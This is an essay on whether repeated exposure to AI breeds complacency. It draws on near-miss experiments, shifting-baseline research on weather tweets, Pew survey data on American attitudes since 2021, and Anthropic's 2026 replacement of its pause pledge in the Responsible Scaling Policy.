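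A later hurricane experiment helps to explain the difference. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some people about an earlier near miss that had no bad consequences, others about one with obvious harm, and a third group about neither. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They felt more optimistic, though their general appetite for risk was no different.

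The Medicare breach could be described as either kind of near miss. Saying that the agent reached no patients' records makes the breach sound like evidence that the system coped. Australia's prime minister used the other framing when he said that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. If these experiments are a guide, the description people hear will affect whether they take precautions, even when both are true. This is a problem for the inoculation argument, because the company that caused a near miss is often the first to describe it and has a strong incentive to stress that nothing terrible happened.

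The experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size outside a laboratory. Most of them asked people to imagine a situation, and Reinhardt, in *Imagining Worse than Reality*, found that hypothetical hurricanes provoke stronger reactions than real ones. Dillon cites a study of actual behaviour. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. When Hurricane Fran threatened later that summer, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

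Reactions may also depend on what people expect others to do. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they had to guess how others would behave, but did not change how people valued the insurance on their own. AI companies are more like the people in the market, since each company decides how careful to be while guessing what its rivals will do.

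The timing of a warning can matter too. In laboratory experiments with repeated choices, some people who had already done well from a risky option kept taking it after an adequate warning. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion whether the warning came before or after the good results. If the same is true of AI, a warning about a product people have used happily for a year may do less good than the same warning on the day of release.

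### How quickly odd weather stops being odd

The best field measurement of a shifting baseline comes from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the county's average for that week in 1981 to 1990.

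People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded as the unusual weather recurred. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold no longer prompted extra tweets in counties that had experienced similar cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years before. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

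People might have tweeted less about extreme temperatures because they had bought better coats and air conditioners and were less bothered by them. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, which showed that people had stopped remarking on the temperatures without becoming more comfortable with them.

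A shifting baseline is dangerous when a problem gets worse slowly, because it hides the total change. If temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year and people compare the present with five years ago, they will always notice a rise of 0.25 °C, even after 50 years, when the total rise is 2.5 °C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a climate projection with high emissions, an average of 26 percent of years this century seemed cooler than normal.

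AI may be different because it changes much faster. Someone comparing the AI of 2026 with that of two to eight years earlier would partly be remembering a time before ChatGPT, so the latest models should seem extraordinary. But people may adjust to AI more quickly than to weather, because many use a chatbot every day but experience the end of March only once a year.

### American opinion since 2021

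If exposure to weak AI dulled concern, surveys should show concern falling as more people used it. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results.

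| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular, and has hardly changed since. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center, so the small changes since 2023 may be chance. Over the same three years, the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT more than doubled, though the wording of that question changed slightly (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). By February 2026, about half of adults used chatbots, and a quarter used them daily. These numbers do not fit a simple version of the habituation argument, in which familiarity makes the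 public relax.

The total held steady, but concern moved sharply in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell in every survey, from 59 percent to 56, 52 and then 47, which is probably too large a fall to be sampling error. The share of this older group who were more excited than concerned only rose from 7 to 8 percent. Most of the change was towards feeling both equally, which is what one might expect if some of them were getting used to AI or had found it useful.

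Young adults may be worrying more about jobs than about catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent two years earlier. Among all adults the figure rose from 64 to 71 percent. Pew's main question does not separate fears about jobs from fears about catastrophe, so the first could have grown while the second faded. It also doesn't measure intensity, so somebody who was terrified of AI in 2023 and is now mildly uneasy might give the same answer both times.

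The question also doesn't show whether AI has become a priority for voters. Respondents compare two feelings about AI, but don't rank it against issues like prices or health care. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI and never consider it when voting. This matters for the third condition, that people respond, because legislators have little to fear from concern that doesn't affect votes.

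Pew finished the survey on 28 June 2026, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it can't show how the public reacted to the break-ins. It is a good baseline for measuring that reaction, but even a large change in the next survey would be hard to attribute to the break-ins alone, after an election and months of arguments about jobs.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Standards inside AI companies may matter more than public opinion, because companies decide what to train and release. The most discussed change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy.

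Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required a temporary pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

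The new version removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Government action had been slow, and the political climate had become hostile to regulation. Some safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against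 theft "currently not possible".

Competition was also part of the explanation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

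According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless.

The revision is a weak example of the normalisation of deviance. At NASA, exceptions accumulated flight by flight, and the people who made them mostly believed they were following proper procedure. Anthropic changed its rule openly and explained why. It also says that it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is roughly the opposite of what NASA did with the damaged seals.

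Anthropic's case resembles NASA's in both pressure and timing. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to relax its standard, as cost and schedule did at NASA, and Anthropic relaxed it before reaching the levels where keeping the promise would have been hardest. If every company adjusts its safeguards to what its rivals do, standards can decline across the industry even if no company believes the danger has shrunk.

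Small later changes could also add up. By 26 May Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy. It publishes each version with a marked-up copy showing what changed, which helps prevent unnoticed drift. But the most important comparison is with the 2023 version, because a reader who only compares each version with the one before it can miss the cumulative change, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did.

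Anthropic's explanation is also unusually direct evidence about the inoculation argument. In 2023 the company had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help to coordinate safeguards. These hopes closely match the first and third of the five conditions. Two and a half years later, it reported that effective government engagement was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". Anthropic had an interest in blaming governments for its failure to keep a promise it no longer wanted to keep, but the slow progress of federal legislation supports its account.

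After the promise was dropped, a serious enough incident could still lead a company to halt training. OpenAI halted some training twice later that year.

### When less alarm is correct

People who become less worried about AI may be learning from experience. If they expected a harm that did not appear, they should lower their estimate of the danger, and it would be unfair to call this complacency.

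In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But if the early versions of the technology are too weak to cause the disaster, those years provide no evidence about whether later versions could, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

It matters which harms people stop worrying about. It was reasonable to become less afraid of GPT-2, a fear OpenAI's chief executive now considers misplaced, but not of AI-written scams in general, because those came with stronger models. People who learn correctly from exposure worry less about harms that had a real chance to happen and didn't, and stay worried about harms that weren't yet possible. Habituation would probably reduce both worries.

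A fall in concern doesn't by itself show whether repeated exposure has dulled people's sense of a risk or corrected an overestimate. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive* (2016) mentions that after the Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, people insuring their property lowered their estimates of the risk as more information about earthquakes became public. The paper describes this kind of effect as paradoxical, but if people had been overestimating the risk, the information was correcting their estimates.

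The near-miss experiments offer a better way to tell complacency from learning about the odds. In the hurricane and flood studies, people who had escaped by luck took fewer precautions even when they had information that the risk was high. Dillon thinks the near miss changed how dangerous the event felt to them but not how likely they thought it was. This looks much more like complacency. Researchers could run the same test for AI by giving everyone the same estimate of the danger from an AI agent, describing several harmless break-ins to a randomly chosen half, and asking everyone how much they would spend on safeguards. If the estimate already took those break-ins into account, hearing about them should make no difference.

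Moore and colleagues' comparison of attention with discomfort suggests a test outside the laboratory. If news coverage of voice-cloning fraud fell along with the average loss per victim, people would have good reason to pay less attention. If coverage fell while the average loss stayed the same or grew, they would be getting used to a problem that was no less harmful. The main obstacle is that good figures for AI fraud don't yet exist.

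The most useful evidence from companies would be a written statement, made in advance, of what findings would justify weaker safeguards. An auditor could then check whether the findings came before the change. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge because it had decided that it could not keep the promise alone. By its own account, it had not learned that its models were safer than it feared, and it said it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. The revision was therefore neither correct learning nor ordinary complacency, since Anthropic still took the danger seriously.
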